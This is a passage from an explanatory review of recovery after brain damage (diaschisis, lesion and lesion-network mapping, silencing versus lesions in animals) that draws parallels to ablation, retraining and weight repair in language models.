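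It is also unclear how much crossed cerebellar diaschisis matters to patients. In 2014 Carrera and Tononi found no definite effect on behaviour in humans, monkeys or rodents. *Mapping the Landscape of Diaschisis in Traumatic Brain Injury* (Evans, Tosun and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which stroke patients with the condition had worse movement and thinking than patients without it. The two groups were matched for age and for the type, side and location of the stroke, but Evans and colleagues do not list severity among the matched factors. Sheng and colleagues report that diaschisis is more extensive when the shortage of blood is wider and deeper, so diaschisis could be a sign of a severe stroke and add little disability itself.

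### How common it is

*Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* (Jia, Sheng and Naeije, 2025) combined 66 studies of 3,021 patients whose strokes came from a blocked vessel. It counted diaschisis only where an undamaged area connected to the lesion had reduced blood flow, energy use or activity. On average, 53% of patients had diaschisis (95% confidence interval 47 to 58%). Among patients examined for each type, 49% had crossed cerebellar diaschisis and 52% had diaschisis in the thalamus on the side of the stroke.

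The result depended heavily on the type of scan. The table gives the six methods with at least three studies.

| Method | What it measures | Studies | Patients | Share with diaschisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial spin labelling MRI | Blood flow | 4 | 181 | 67% |
| PET | Blood flow or energy use | 14 | 297 | 58% |
| SPECT | Blood flow | 30 | 959 | 53% |
| CT perfusion | Blood flow and volume | 10 | 1,066 | 49% |
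| Functional MRI | Blood oxygen, as a sign of activity | 3 | 66 | 42% |
| Contrast-based perfusion MRI | Passage of an injected agent | 3 | 414 | 28% |

The studies' results also varied widely, even among those that used the same method. Jia and colleagues therefore describe 53% as an average over different methods and patients and warn against reading it as the true frequency in any clinic. Researchers also set different thresholds for calling an area abnormal, and 51 of the 66 studies looked only at the cerebellum.

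These data can't confirm that diaschisis fades. In the SPECT studies, 50% of patients scanned in the first week had it, as did 58% of those scanned later. In the PET studies, the figures were 46% and 53%. But the early and late groups contained different people, and the differences are well within the margin of error. Only six studies scanned the same patients again, and the intervals, from three days to five years, varied too much to combine the results.

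### Remote effects during a task

An undamaged area may fail at one task and work normally in another. Carrera and Tononi describe a 2001 study by Cathy Price and colleagues of four patients with damage to Broca's area, a left frontal region important for speech. When the patients read, an undamaged region in the lower part of the temporal lobe responded less than normal. In one patient, the same region did respond during a task about word meaning, so it could still work and apparently lacked only the input it needed for reading. Price and colleagues called this dynamic diaschisis.

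Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues measured a similar effect in more detail in *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage*. Their patient, SM, had injured his head in a car accident about 29 years earlier, at 18. He sees edges and colours normally but has visual agnosia, a difficulty in recognising what he sees. In an earlier test he named 61% of pictured objects, compared with 97% for healthy people. When the researchers cut each picture into four squares and shuffled them, his score fell to 9% and the healthy group's to about 80%.

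SM's known lesion is in the right hemisphere and measures only about a cubic centimetre. Earlier scans had shown that the matching area on the left responded normally when he simply looked at objects, and abnormally when he had to tell them apart. In the new experiment, the researchers recorded his brain's electrical activity with 128 electrodes while he viewed pictures cut into up to 256 shuffled squares. They measured how steeply the response changed as the scrambling increased, and compared this slope with that of five healthy people. The slope was lower than normal around the lesion and in another visual area of the right hemisphere at most frequencies. In the intact left hemisphere it was lower only between 4 and 8 cycles per second.

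SM is an imperfect case of diaschisis for two reasons. First, a remote effect that lasts for decades hardly fits a definition that requires a return to normal. Second, as Evans and colleagues note, a head injury can tear fibres throughout the brain, so SM's left hemisphere may have damage that the scans missed. The experiment clearly shows that the left hemisphere responds abnormally, but it is weaker evidence that the lesion on the right is the cause.

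In both studies, the result depended on what the patient was doing, just as the apparent role of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small depended on the text.

### Does the right hemisphere help with language?

Many people with aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke regain some speech, and the right hemisphere often becomes more active during recovery. Dorothee Saur and colleagues tracked this change in *Dynamics of Language Reorganization after Stroke* (2006). They scanned fourteen patients about two days, twelve days and ten months after the stroke, while the patients listened to speech.

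Two days after the stroke, the surviving language areas on the left responded weakly. By twelve days, activity had risen in both hemispheres and was strongest in the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area. The patients with the largest rise in that area also improved most. After ten months, the strongest activity had returned to the left, and language had improved further.

The left hemisphere's weak early response looks like diaschisis, because the areas involved had survived the stroke and later recovered. The rise on the right is harder to explain. The right hemisphere may have taken on part of the work, as the link with improvement suggests. But patients who improve for any reason can also do more of the task in the scanner, and so activate more of the brain.

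The right hemisphere might also hinder recovery. Each hemisphere partly restrains the other, so a stroke on the left can free the right from that restraint, and the right may then suppress the left's surviving tissue. Carrera and Tononi classify early overactivity in the undamaged hemisphere as a possible form of diaschisis, because it starts soon after the stroke and recedes as patients recover. They acknowledge that recovery mechanisms start just as early, which makes them hard to separate from diaschisis.

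A third view is that the activity reflects effort. Understanding a sentence takes more effort with a damaged language system, and hard tasks engage more of a healthy brain too. In Saur's study, though, activity was lowest two days after the stroke, when listening must have been hardest. This counts against a simple version of the effort account, but a patient who understands nothing may stop trying.

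Stronger connections may accompany better or worse language abilities, depending on the connection. In a study of people with aphasia that Carrera and Tononi describe, a stronger influence of the left temporal lobe on the right one was associated with worse perception of speech sounds, while a stronger connection within the right hemisphere was associated with a better grasp of meaning.

Correlations can't show whether activity in the right hemisphere helps patients speak after a stroke, but disrupting that activity could. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull, can briefly disrupt a small area of cortex. If speech gets worse, the area was helping, and if speech improves, it was hindering. No change would suggest that the activity was a by-product, at least for that task. Researchers already use this stimulation as a treatment to reduce overactivity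 in the undamaged hemisphere. It is cruder than holding the backup heads of GPT-2 small at their normal outputs, as Gong and colleagues did, because nobody is sure whether the pulses suppress signals, interrupt them or add noise.

### New functions or existing ones

Even if the right hemisphere helps, it need not have learned anything new. Researchers often say that the brain "reorganises" after damage, meaning that an area takes over a function it did not have before. In *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer review ten influential studies behind this idea and conclude that none shows such a takeover. They argue that the brain instead strengthens or uncovers abilities it already had.

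Makin and Krakauer discuss an experiment in which monkeys lost a finger. The patch of cortex that had responded to that finger began to respond to the neighbouring fingers. They argue that the patch had always received weaker signals from those fingers, and that losing the main signal revealed them, rather than the neighbouring fingers taking over vacant space. They explain recovery from stroke in a similar way, as the result of training that makes better use of the surviving pathways.

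Von Monakow had raised a related objection. He couldn't see how an area could take on an unfamiliar function without harming its own, and he thought the end of diaschisis was a simpler explanation for recovery.

Other researchers describe the brain as more flexible than Makin and Krakauer do. Carrera and Tononi list vicariation, in which intact areas take over the functions of damaged ones, among the mechanisms of recovery. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure describe changes in receptors and connections throughout the cortex and expect new functional connections to appear. But Makin and Krakauer accept that connections change in strength, so evidence of such changes refutes their view only if it also shows an area doing something it could not do before.

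The dispute is partly about what "reorganisation" means. If it means any lasting change in how brain areas share work, it is common after a stroke. In the stricter sense, where an area takes over a function it did not have before, proof requires knowing what the area did before the damage, and stroke patients rarely have a scan from that time. Researchers do have such a record for GPT-2 small. Its backup heads already contributed slightly to predicting the right name before the ablation, which fits Makin and Krakauer's account better than the idea of a takeover.

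### Why maps of lesions mislead

Researchers often compare many patients to find where in the brain a function resides. The usual method, voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, divides the brain image into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, the method uses a statistical test to compare patients with damage there to patients without it. If the patients with damage have more trouble speaking, researchers add the voxel to the map for speech.

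This would work well if lesions fell at random, but a blocked vessel damages the same neighbouring areas together in one patient after another. Suppose that speech fails after damage to area A or area C, and that area B, which lies between them, has nothing to do with speech. Of 100 hypothetical patients, 20 have a lesion covering A and B, 20 have one covering B and C, and 60 have damage elsewhere.

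| Area tested | Speech problems with damage there | Speech problems without damage there |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| B | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
| C | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |

Damage to area B predicts speech problems perfectly, so the map points to the one area that doesn't matter. Testing 1,000 patients with the same pattern of lesions would only make the wrong answer more certain. Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023) make the same point about real data in *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping*. They trained a neural network on 5,500 images of strokes from 4,788 patients to model the patterns of damage and the critical areas together. The network located the critical areas much more accurately than three established methods.

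To know the right answer in advance, the researchers chose the critical area themselves. They placed real lesions over it and gave each simulated patient a deficit according to how much the two overlapped. Diaschisis does not follow this rule, since an area can fail without being damaged. The results therefore show that the method can account for the pattern of blood vessels, but not that it can account for remote effects.

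The time of testing also distorts lesion maps. Maps made soon after a stroke include the effects of diaschisis, and later ones miss deficits that patients have overcome, so combining patients tested at different times mixes the two errors.

Without a scan from before the stroke, researchers can't tell how much two patients already differed. Sheng and colleagues report that people whose brains had shrunk more before the stroke recover less well, regardless of lesion size. Someone who compares only the lesions may attribute the difference in recovery to the damaged area.

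### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Patients with the same symptom often have damage in quite different places. Lesion network mapping, which Michael Fox of Harvard and others developed in 2015, starts from the idea that these places belong to one network. Researchers would ideally measure how a patient's damaged tissue connected with the rest of the brain, but they have no functional scan from before the injury, as *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* points out. They use scans of healthy volunteers instead, in three steps:

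1. They mark the patient's lesion on a standard brain.
2. In about 1,000 healthy people at rest, they measure how closely the activity at that place rises and falls with activity everywhere else.
3. They repeat this for every patient with the symptom, and keep the areas that most of the lesions connect to.

The resulting map shows which areas are connected to the lesions in a typical healthy brain. It does not measure whether those areas stopped working in the patients, so it is not a map of diaschisis.

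van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, noticed that published maps for very different conditions looked alike. The map for post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, correlated at 0.73 with one for cognitive decline in Parkinson's disease. They traced the similarity to the arithmetic, which they reduced to

map = sum over patients of (M × C)

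M records which regions each patient lost. C is a table of the connections between all regions in the healthy volunteers, and it is the same in every study. The map adds up the rows of C that correspond to the patients' lesions. If the lesions are widely scattered, the total approaches the sum of all rows, in which the best-connected regions always score highest.

An invented brain with four regions shows the effect. H is a hub with strong connections to the other three.

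| | P | Q | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections of P | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Connections of Q | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Connections of R | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average map for symptom 1 (lesions in P and Q) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average map for symptom 2 (lesions in Q and R) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Both maps peak at H, although no patient has damage there, and a researcher might propose H as a target for treating both symptoms.

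Van den Heuvel and colleagues re-analysed 102 published maps and found that 78 significantly resembled the sum of all rows. With as few as 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for such studies, a map's correlation with that sum exceeded 0.62. For several conditions, moving the lesions to random places produced nearly the same maps. Of the 78 maps with available lesion data, 70 did not differ significantly from maps of random lesions.

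Fox and his Harvard colleague Shan Siddiqi replied with a re-analysis of their own data in February 2026. Voyles Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that they argue the critique overlooks specificity testing, which compares the map for one symptom with maps for others. In the invented example, subtracting one map from the other removes H and leaves a difference between P and R. Siddiqi says he had the same doubts when he first used the method, but its results remained specific to each condition despite his attempts to break it. Fox concedes that his group never published a clear guide to the necessary tests.

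Martijn van den Heuvel answers that no additional test can help, because every map still comes from the same table. His group ran the standard tests, including the one for specificity, on sets of simulated lesions. When the lesions in a set overlapped by about a quarter, 97% of the sets produced significant areas. Strokes overlap in this way regardless of the symptom, because they follow the blood vessels. A significant difference between two maps may therefore show only that the two groups of patients had damage in different places.

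The critique leaves little reason to trust a map for a single condition without a comparison, but it does not prove that comparisons are worthless. František Váša of King's College London told Voyles Askham that the truth lies between the two sides, because similar maps can still contain some information about each condition. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, also found that maps for unrelated conditions converge, and suggests that the shared pattern may be interesting in itself. If the arithmetic alone produces the pattern, however, that pattern would appear whether or not the conditions have anything in common.

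The outcome matters beyond brain mapping, because at least seven clinical trials were using lesion network mapping in April 2026, some of them to choose where to stimulate the brain. A more direct test is whether the maps can predict new patients' symptoms. Váša points to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict people's deficits after a stroke.

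## Silencing a brain area for a while or destroying it for good

Unlike researchers who study strokes, those who work with animals can choose which brain area to disable. They can destroy it in some animals and silence it for an hour or so in others. The two methods often give different results, and silencing usually impairs the animals more. This means that the methods can't both simply show what the area does.

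Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied this disagreement in rats and songbirds, using skills that an animal can't practise by accident. An animal with a damaged eye-movement area keeps moving its eyes all day, so nobody can tell whether it recovered without practice or relearned. But an animal can't practise pressing a lever in a certain rhythm if the experimenter takes the lever away.

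### Skills that survive a lesion but not a drug

The rats earned water by pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. The same laboratory had already shown that rats keep this skill after losing much of their motor cortex, when testing resumes five to ten days after surgery.

Otchy and colleagues injected the silencing drug muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. The share of trials within 20% of the right interval fell steeply, and the paw movements became irregular. At larger doses, two of the rats made only a few single presses and earned no rewards. Each test lasted only ten minutes, so the rats had little time to adapt.

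One rat received the weakest dose and still performed badly. The researchers later destroyed its motor cortex, and ten days after the surgery it pressed the lever as well as before. The drug probably did not reach more tissue than the lesion did, since they estimate that the injections affected a far smaller volume.

Exciting the area also disrupted the learned sequence. In five other rats, the researchers used light to stimulate motor cortex for 50 milliseconds or one second, starting at the first press. The same light produced no visible movement in a resting rat.

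The birds were zebra finches, whose adult males sing one learned song with hardly any variation. An area called HVC is thought to set the song's timing, and it receives excitatory signals from a small area nearby, Nif. In five finches, a toxin destroyed Nif on both sides. These birds did not sing until two days after the surgery, and then sang much as before. Five others received muscimol in Nif and typically sang within twenty minutes, but their songs had lost their structure and resembled the babbling of young birds or the songs of adults without an HVC. The same dose slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

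An older study silenced Nif in adult birds and found no obvious change in song. Otchy and colleagues consider its conclusions tentative, partly because it is unclear how much drug was delivered.

### Recordings from the downstream area

The bilateral lesions left a gap in the evidence because the birds did not sing on the days when something might have been recovering. Otchy and colleagues therefore implanted electrodes in eleven birds, destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while the birds were awake, and recorded from HVC on the same side throughout. Most of the analysis covers the four birds in which the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif.

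HVC's spontaneous firing collapsed at once, then returned with a time constant of 3.4 hours. For a recovery of this kind, the share of the loss that remains after t hours is

remaining loss = e^(−t/3.4)

so about 37% of the loss remains after 3.4 hours and 5% after ten. The birds sang again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was reliably back to its old form. By the third, HVC's activity during song differed from the earlier pattern by no more than such recordings normally drift. The strength of that activity recovered mainly by day and its timing mainly at night, which led the researchers to suggest that sleep helps.

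Across all the birds, the disturbance grew with the share of Nif destroyed, with correlations of about −0.9. This suggests that the cause was the missing input rather than the current itself, which could also have disturbed HVC.

To explain the recovery, the researchers modeled HVC as a chain of 80 groups of neurons, in which each group's firing triggers the next. Input from Nif adds excitation to every neuron. Without it, many neurons stay below their firing threshold, and activity slows down or dies out partway along the chain. Each model neuron then adjusts its sensitivity until it fires about as often as it did before, a process called homeostatic regulation, and activity reaches the end of the chain again. The model predicts that songs just after a lesion should be slow and often break off early, which matches the birds' songs. The recordings show directly that HVC recovered, but the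 evidence for how it recovered is weaker because it rests on the fit with this model, and the researchers don't exclude other mechanisms.

Giulio Tononi, who co-wrote the review that sorts diaschisis into four kinds, said in The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that nobody had shown so explicitly that an acute manipulation can have effects at a distance. The optogenetics pioneer Karl Deisseroth was less surprised. He said in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, reprinted in Scientific American, that the brain works on several timescales, so any one manipulation may give only partial information.

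### Three explanations for recovery

When an ability returns after a lesion, the damaged area may never have been needed for it, another area may have taken over the work, or a downstream area may have returned to normal activity after losing an input. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Effect of brief silencing before any recovery | Does recovery need practice? | Effect of brief silencing after recovery |
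|---|---|---|---|
| The area was never needed | None | There is nothing to recover | None |
| Another area took over | Ability fails | Yes, if the other area has to learn | None if the takeover is permanent, failure if the animal has gone back to the first area |
| A downstream area regained its balance | Ability fails | No | None, as long as the downstream area keeps its new settings |

In the finches, the evidence favours the explanation that HVC, which is downstream of Nif, regained its balance after the lesion. Briefly silencing Nif ruined the song, so HVC was relying on Nif in some way. The birds with lesions on both sides recovered without singing, and the recordings show HVC failing and then returning to normal. The birds with a lesion on one side sang during their recovery, so practice might have helped them.

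The evidence from the rats is less complete. Researchers did not yet know which circuits produce the lever sequence, so Otchy and colleagues had no known downstream area to record from. Recovery without practice also doesn't rule out that another area took over, because an area that already had the skill would not need to learn it.

Other experiments suggest relearning. Quintana and colleagues summarise a study in which mice performed a task with their whiskers. Silencing the whisker area of the cortex impaired the mice, while mice whose whisker area had been destroyed recovered within about two days, but only through experience with the task. In another study, mice that had learned to tell pure tones apart recovered this ability within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but mice whose auditory cortex was kept silent with light did not recover in the same time. A lesion may therefore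 set off repair processes that silencing does not.

### Instructive and permissive areas

Otchy and colleagues borrowed a distinction from genetics to describe their findings. An area is *instructive* for a behaviour if it contributes essential information or computation that the animal can't get elsewhere. It is *permissive* if the behaviour needs its activity at that moment but takes no essential information from it. A radio's power cable is permissive in this sense, because the radio needs it to play but receives the programme through the aerial.

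They conclude that Nif is permissive for adult song and motor cortex for the lever sequence. The label describes an area's role in a particular behaviour, because a young finch needs Nif to learn its song by imitation, and a rat needs motor cortex to learn the lever task.

Recovery from a lesion can't by itself show whether a brain area is permissive or instructive, though some researchers have treated it as a sign of a permissive area. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* argues that brains and behaviour can change so much that other circuits could probably take over from an instructive area as well.

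Quintana and colleagues designed a three-stage experiment to do so, in which mice that had recovered their sensitivity to faint stimuli went back to brief silencing:

1. For several days, light silenced the visual cortex on a third of the trials, and the thirteen mice did badly on those trials.
2. For six days, the light stayed on throughout each session. On the first full day, the mice regained most of their sensitivity.
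3. For four more sessions, the light again came on for a third of the trials. The deficit returned on the first day and ended up as large as it had been in the first stage.

Brief silencing of visual cortex still mattered in the third stage. It should not have if a downstream area had merely got used to working without visual cortex, or if the mice had permanently moved the task to another area. Quintana and colleagues conclude that visual cortex is instructive and that mice use it by default, although other areas can stand in for it.

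The mice did about as well in the first fifth of a long session as at the end of the previous one. This counts against the possibility that the downstream area regained its balance during each long session and lost it overnight, when visual cortex was working normally. If it had, the mice should have started every long session badly.

This use of "instructive" is looser than that of Otchy and colleagues. Mice that can detect the stimuli without visual cortex evidently have another source of the information, so visual cortex would not be instructive under the stricter definition. The experiment also doesn't establish that another area took over. In recordings of continuous silencing, the light suppressed about three quarters of the firing, so some visual signal may have survived. The mice could have learned to respond to a weak signal on days when it was weak on every trial, and stopped doing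 so when normal trials returned. That would produce the same three results.

Permanent lesions in the same study show why a reversible method was necessary. Seven mice that lost their visual cortex recovered much, but not all, of their sensitivity within ten days. The researchers then found that many neurons had died in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. The lasting deficit could therefore have come from the missing cortex or from the loss of neurons in the thalamus.

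### Recovery while an area stays silent

Monkeys can compensate for a silenced brain area within a single session. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) studied LIP, an area of the parietal lobe whose neurons become more active as evidence builds up for an eye movement in a certain direction. Two monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and two judged which of two spots had appeared first. They answered by looking to one side.

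The researchers silenced LIP in one hemisphere, using muscimol in three monkeys and, in the fourth, a drug that acts on a receptor they had introduced into the neurons. All four began to avoid the side opposite the silenced hemisphere. When the correct answer lay on that side, they chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 80 to 100% when it lay on the other side. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone after 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions.

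Recordings showed that LIP activity stayed suppressed throughout each session, so the compensation did not come from LIP recovering. At the end of the experiment, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side. This suggests that the compensation was specific to the trained task, since a general return to balance in some downstream area should have removed that preference too, unless choosing treats depends on different circuits.

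Jeurissen and colleagues attribute the compensation to unaffected parts of the decision network, such as LIP in the other hemisphere. Alternatively, the monkeys might have noticed that they were losing rewards on one side and looked there more often. The data also fit this explanation, because silencing mainly shifted the monkeys' preference and had no consistent effect on how well they could tell stimuli apart. In that case, the monkeys corrected a bias without any other area doing what LIP had done.

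The speed of this recovery may explain why one earlier study of silenced LIP found only tiny biases and another found none. Averaging over a long session mixes the first hundred trials, where the deficit is clear, with several hundred in which it has mostly gone. Both studies also silenced only about two thirds of the volume that Jeurissen and colleagues did.

Compensation can be even faster. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) recorded from the premotor cortex of mice, where activity during the delay before a movement predicts which movement the mouse will make. After they briefly silenced one hemisphere with light, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both hemispheres, the information about the movement did not come back, so the intact side must have supplied it when only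 one was silenced. Mice still maintained the activity after the researchers cut the fibres connecting the hemispheres, so each side can also hold the plan alone.

This recovery differs from the monkeys' because the premotor cortex itself resumed working and got its lost information back from a copy, whereas the monkeys' behaviour improved while LIP stayed silent.

A copy in the other hemisphere does not always restore lost information. In a follow-up with 27 mice, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) silenced one side during the 1.7 seconds in which a mouse had to remember whether to lick left or right. Average accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 77.3%. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its information while the other was silent, and the silenced side recovered. In others, the left hemisphere drove the right, so silencing the left erased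 the plan on both sides and neither recovered.

Before the silencing, both hemispheres carried the plan in all these mice, so recordings would have suggested that every mouse had a backup. The difference also depended on the task. When the researchers moved the touch stimulus from the right whiskers to the left, the right hemisphere tended to become the driver.

### A normal song from abnormal activity

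The finches that lost Nif regained both their song and the usual activity in HVC. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, describe birds that regained their song without fully regaining that activity. The researchers disturbed HVC itself, using a virus to make some of its inhibitory neurons produce tetanus toxin. The toxin permanently stopped these neurons from passing on signals, though they could still fire.

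The song began to break down two to five days after the injection, and by day ten it bore no resemblance to the original. It started to regain its structure after 40 to 50 days, and around day 70 it was highly similar to the original.

Firing in HVC rose at first, as expected after a loss of inhibition, and the researchers recorded several bursts that looked like seizures. After about three weeks, firing had dropped below normal, and it was still low on day 70, when the birds sang properly. In RA, the area that HVC drives, firing was low at first and then too high. Slow electrical waves in HVC also stayed unusually strong. Other measures returned to normal, including the large voltage swings that had appeared at night and the timing of individual neurons relative to the slow waves. Torok and colleagues conclude that the circuit settled into a new state that can produce the old song.

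A simple return to balance does not explain this, because a circuit that restores its own firing rates should have ended up with normal ones. Torok and colleagues recorded the birds while they slept, because the damaged song varied too much to line up one performance with another. Activity during singing may have been closer to normal. Practice may also have contributed, as the birds kept vocalising during the two months when their song was wrong.

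The recovery took about 70 days instead of two or three. One plausible reason is that neurons can offset a missing input by becoming more excitable, while a network that has lost much of its inhibition needs a new way to control its activity. The number of microglia, brain immune cells that also help reshape connections, rose threefold, which fits the idea of rewiring, and was normal again by day 90.

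### Compensation that needs no learning

One supposed advantage of temporary silencing is that it gives the brain no time to adapt. However, Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016) propose in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* that neurons that share a task can make up for the loss of one of them immediately, with no change in their connections.

In the simplest example, two neurons together represent a number x, such as the brightness of a light. A later area reads x by adding their firing rates, r₁ + r₂. If x is 300, each neuron can fire 150 times a second. When one dies, the sum drops to 150 unless the other doubles its rate.

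Barrett and colleagues assume that the network keeps the following quantity as small as possible:

E = (x − r₁ − r₂)² + β(r₁² + r₂²)

The first term is the error in the readout. The second is a penalty on firing, weighted by the small number β. With both neurons alive, E is smallest when each fires at x/(2 + β). If r₁ is fixed at 0, E is smallest when the other neuron fires at x/(1 + β). For x = 300 and β = 0.1, the two neurons fire at about 143 each, for a sum of 286. After the loss, the remaining neuron fires at about 273, which makes up for almost all of the loss but leaves a small error.

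A circuit can compensate for a lost neuron without calculating anything. In a model with two neurons, each neuron's voltage tracks the error that is still uncorrected. When one fires, it reduces the error and inhibits the other, so the two take turns. If one dies, the other no longer receives that inhibition, so it reaches its threshold sooner and fires about twice as often.

The equation also gives the response to a partial loss. If an experimenter holds the first neuron at a rate c, E is smallest when the second fires at (x − c)/(1 + β), which is linear in c. Barrett and colleagues don't discuss language models, but the backup heads of GPT-2 small also respond linearly as the name movers weaken. In Barrett's model, the neurons inhibit each other continuously, so the second can keep correcting until little error remains, but in a transformer only later components can react, and each reacts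 once.

In a larger version with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, the network still tracked its signal after losing three quarters of either population. Barrett and colleagues call the limit of this compensation the recovery boundary. It depends on which neurons die as well as how many. A network of 32 neurons that represented two signals coped with losing 25% of its neurons. After losing half, including every neuron that could represent negative values of the first signal, it could no longer represent those values but still represented the second signal almost as before. When neurons were lost at random, the network coped with losing 70 to 80% of them, or 40 to 50% if no neuron could fire more than 80 times a second.

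Barrett and colleagues compared their predictions with data from the eye-movement system of goldfish, the wind-sensing system of crickets and the visual cortex of mammals, but say the predictions have not yet been strictly tested. If they are right, briefly silencing part of an area can make the area look less important than it is, even on the first trial. This error would be the opposite of the one Otchy and colleagues found, and researchers could not tell from the animal's behaviour which of the two had occurred.

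Spare neurons do not guarantee this protection. *The geometry of robustness in spiking neural networks* (Calaim, Dehmelt and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same line of work, shows that if many neurons detect the same feature without influencing one another, removing some of them weakens the signal in proportion. It also shows that a trained network of 1,000 neurons, far more than its two-dimensional output required, broke down under small disturbances. Networks of coordinated neurons withstand broad inhibition, but Calaim and colleagues predict that a little extra excitation, even of a single neuron, will disturb them. Experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how fragile a brain area is, depending on whether they stimulate or silence it.

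### What a frozen network can't do

The studies so far differ in how long recovery took and in what came back.

| What the experimenters disabled | Time to recovery | What recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers in GPT-2 small | The same run | Most of the gap between the right and the wrong name |
| Premotor cortex on one side, briefly | Less than 1.7 seconds | Most of the information about the planned movement |
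| Area LIP on one side | A few hundred trials | Unbiased choices in the trained task |
| Visual cortex, throughout each session | About a day | Most of the sensitivity to faint stimuli |
| Nif | Two to three days | Song and the usual activity in HVC |
| Some inhibitory neurons in HVC | About 70 days | Song, but not all of the usual activity |

A language model with fixed weights has only the response in the first row, so ablating a head affects the thousandth prompt just as it would have if that prompt had come first. Ablation therefore resembles Otchy and colleagues' muscimol injections more than their lesions, and if it distorts a result by disrupting downstream components, waiting will not correct the distortion.

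Experimenters can partly make up for this by choosing what replaces a head's output. Suppose a head adds the same vector on every prompt, and later layers have come to depend on it. The head is then permissive in Otchy and colleagues' sense. Zero ablation removes the constant vector and may do great damage, while mean ablation leaves it in place and does none. An instructive head contributes something that varies with the prompt, so mean ablation should also do damage. Comparing the two ablations therefore gives some of the information that comparing brief silencing with a lesion gives in animals. The equivalent experiment in an animal would replace an area's activity with its own average while the animal performs, which would be very hard to do.

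### Retraining after removal

The nearest thing to slow recovery in an artificial network is further training after the damage. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied three small models that had learned to mark names of people, places and organisations in a text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each responded to place names, removed the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the models. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of names a model finds with the share of its marked names that are correct. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

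| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its performance and regained most of it after two epochs of retraining. The figures for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did more damage than removing the neurons ranked most important for place names, which casts doubt on the ranking, at least for this model. After retraining, DistilGPT2 did better than before the removal. The original model had trained on the task for only three epochs, so part of the apparent recovery comes from the extra training.

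Lo and colleagues also found that place names, which had been represented mostly in later layers, appeared in earlier ones after retraining. The neurons that came to represent them had often responded to related words before the removal, and many now responded to a mixture of old and new concepts. These neurons did take over the lost function, but they were already close to the task, which fits Makin and Krakauer's view of recovery in brains.

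A model can also recover from damage without further training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with 27 billion parameters a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of a matrix through which one MLP layer writes to the residual stream. The new values were random numbers of up to 10.1, while the originals had not exceeded 0.071. The copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems, while the intact model solved 58.5%.

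The intact model could read the copy's weights, run the copy on practice problems and write new values, but it could not read its own undamaged weights or use any training method. It found the matrix by comparing the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one. It then capped the weights in this matrix and nineteen others at fifteen times the typical size. The copy's accuracy rose from 0 to 33.0%. On six sets of image problems not used in the repair, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the intact model's accuracy. Models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters from the same family failed to repair their own copies.

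Fan and colleagues compare this to an injured animal that recovers without being raised anew. The comparison is loose, because an undamaged model made the repairs, and injured animals have no equivalent help. Their control experiments are more informative about function. Shrinking only the damaged matrix's weights raised accuracy to 55.0%, so the changes to the other nineteen matrices had done harm. The repaired rows still held random numbers unrelated to the originals, but the numbers were now small. The copy thus came within 3.5 points of the intact model without the information those rows had contained. Almost all of the damage had come from the oversized numbers, which disrupted the later layers' computations. An experimenter who knew only that accuracy had fallen from 58.5% to zero might have concluded that those eight rows were essential for solving mathematics problems.

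## Removing several parts at once

Suppose two parts of a system, A and B, can each do the same job alone, and a third part, C, plays no role in it. The system scores 1 if the job gets done and 0 if it doesn't.

| Parts removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
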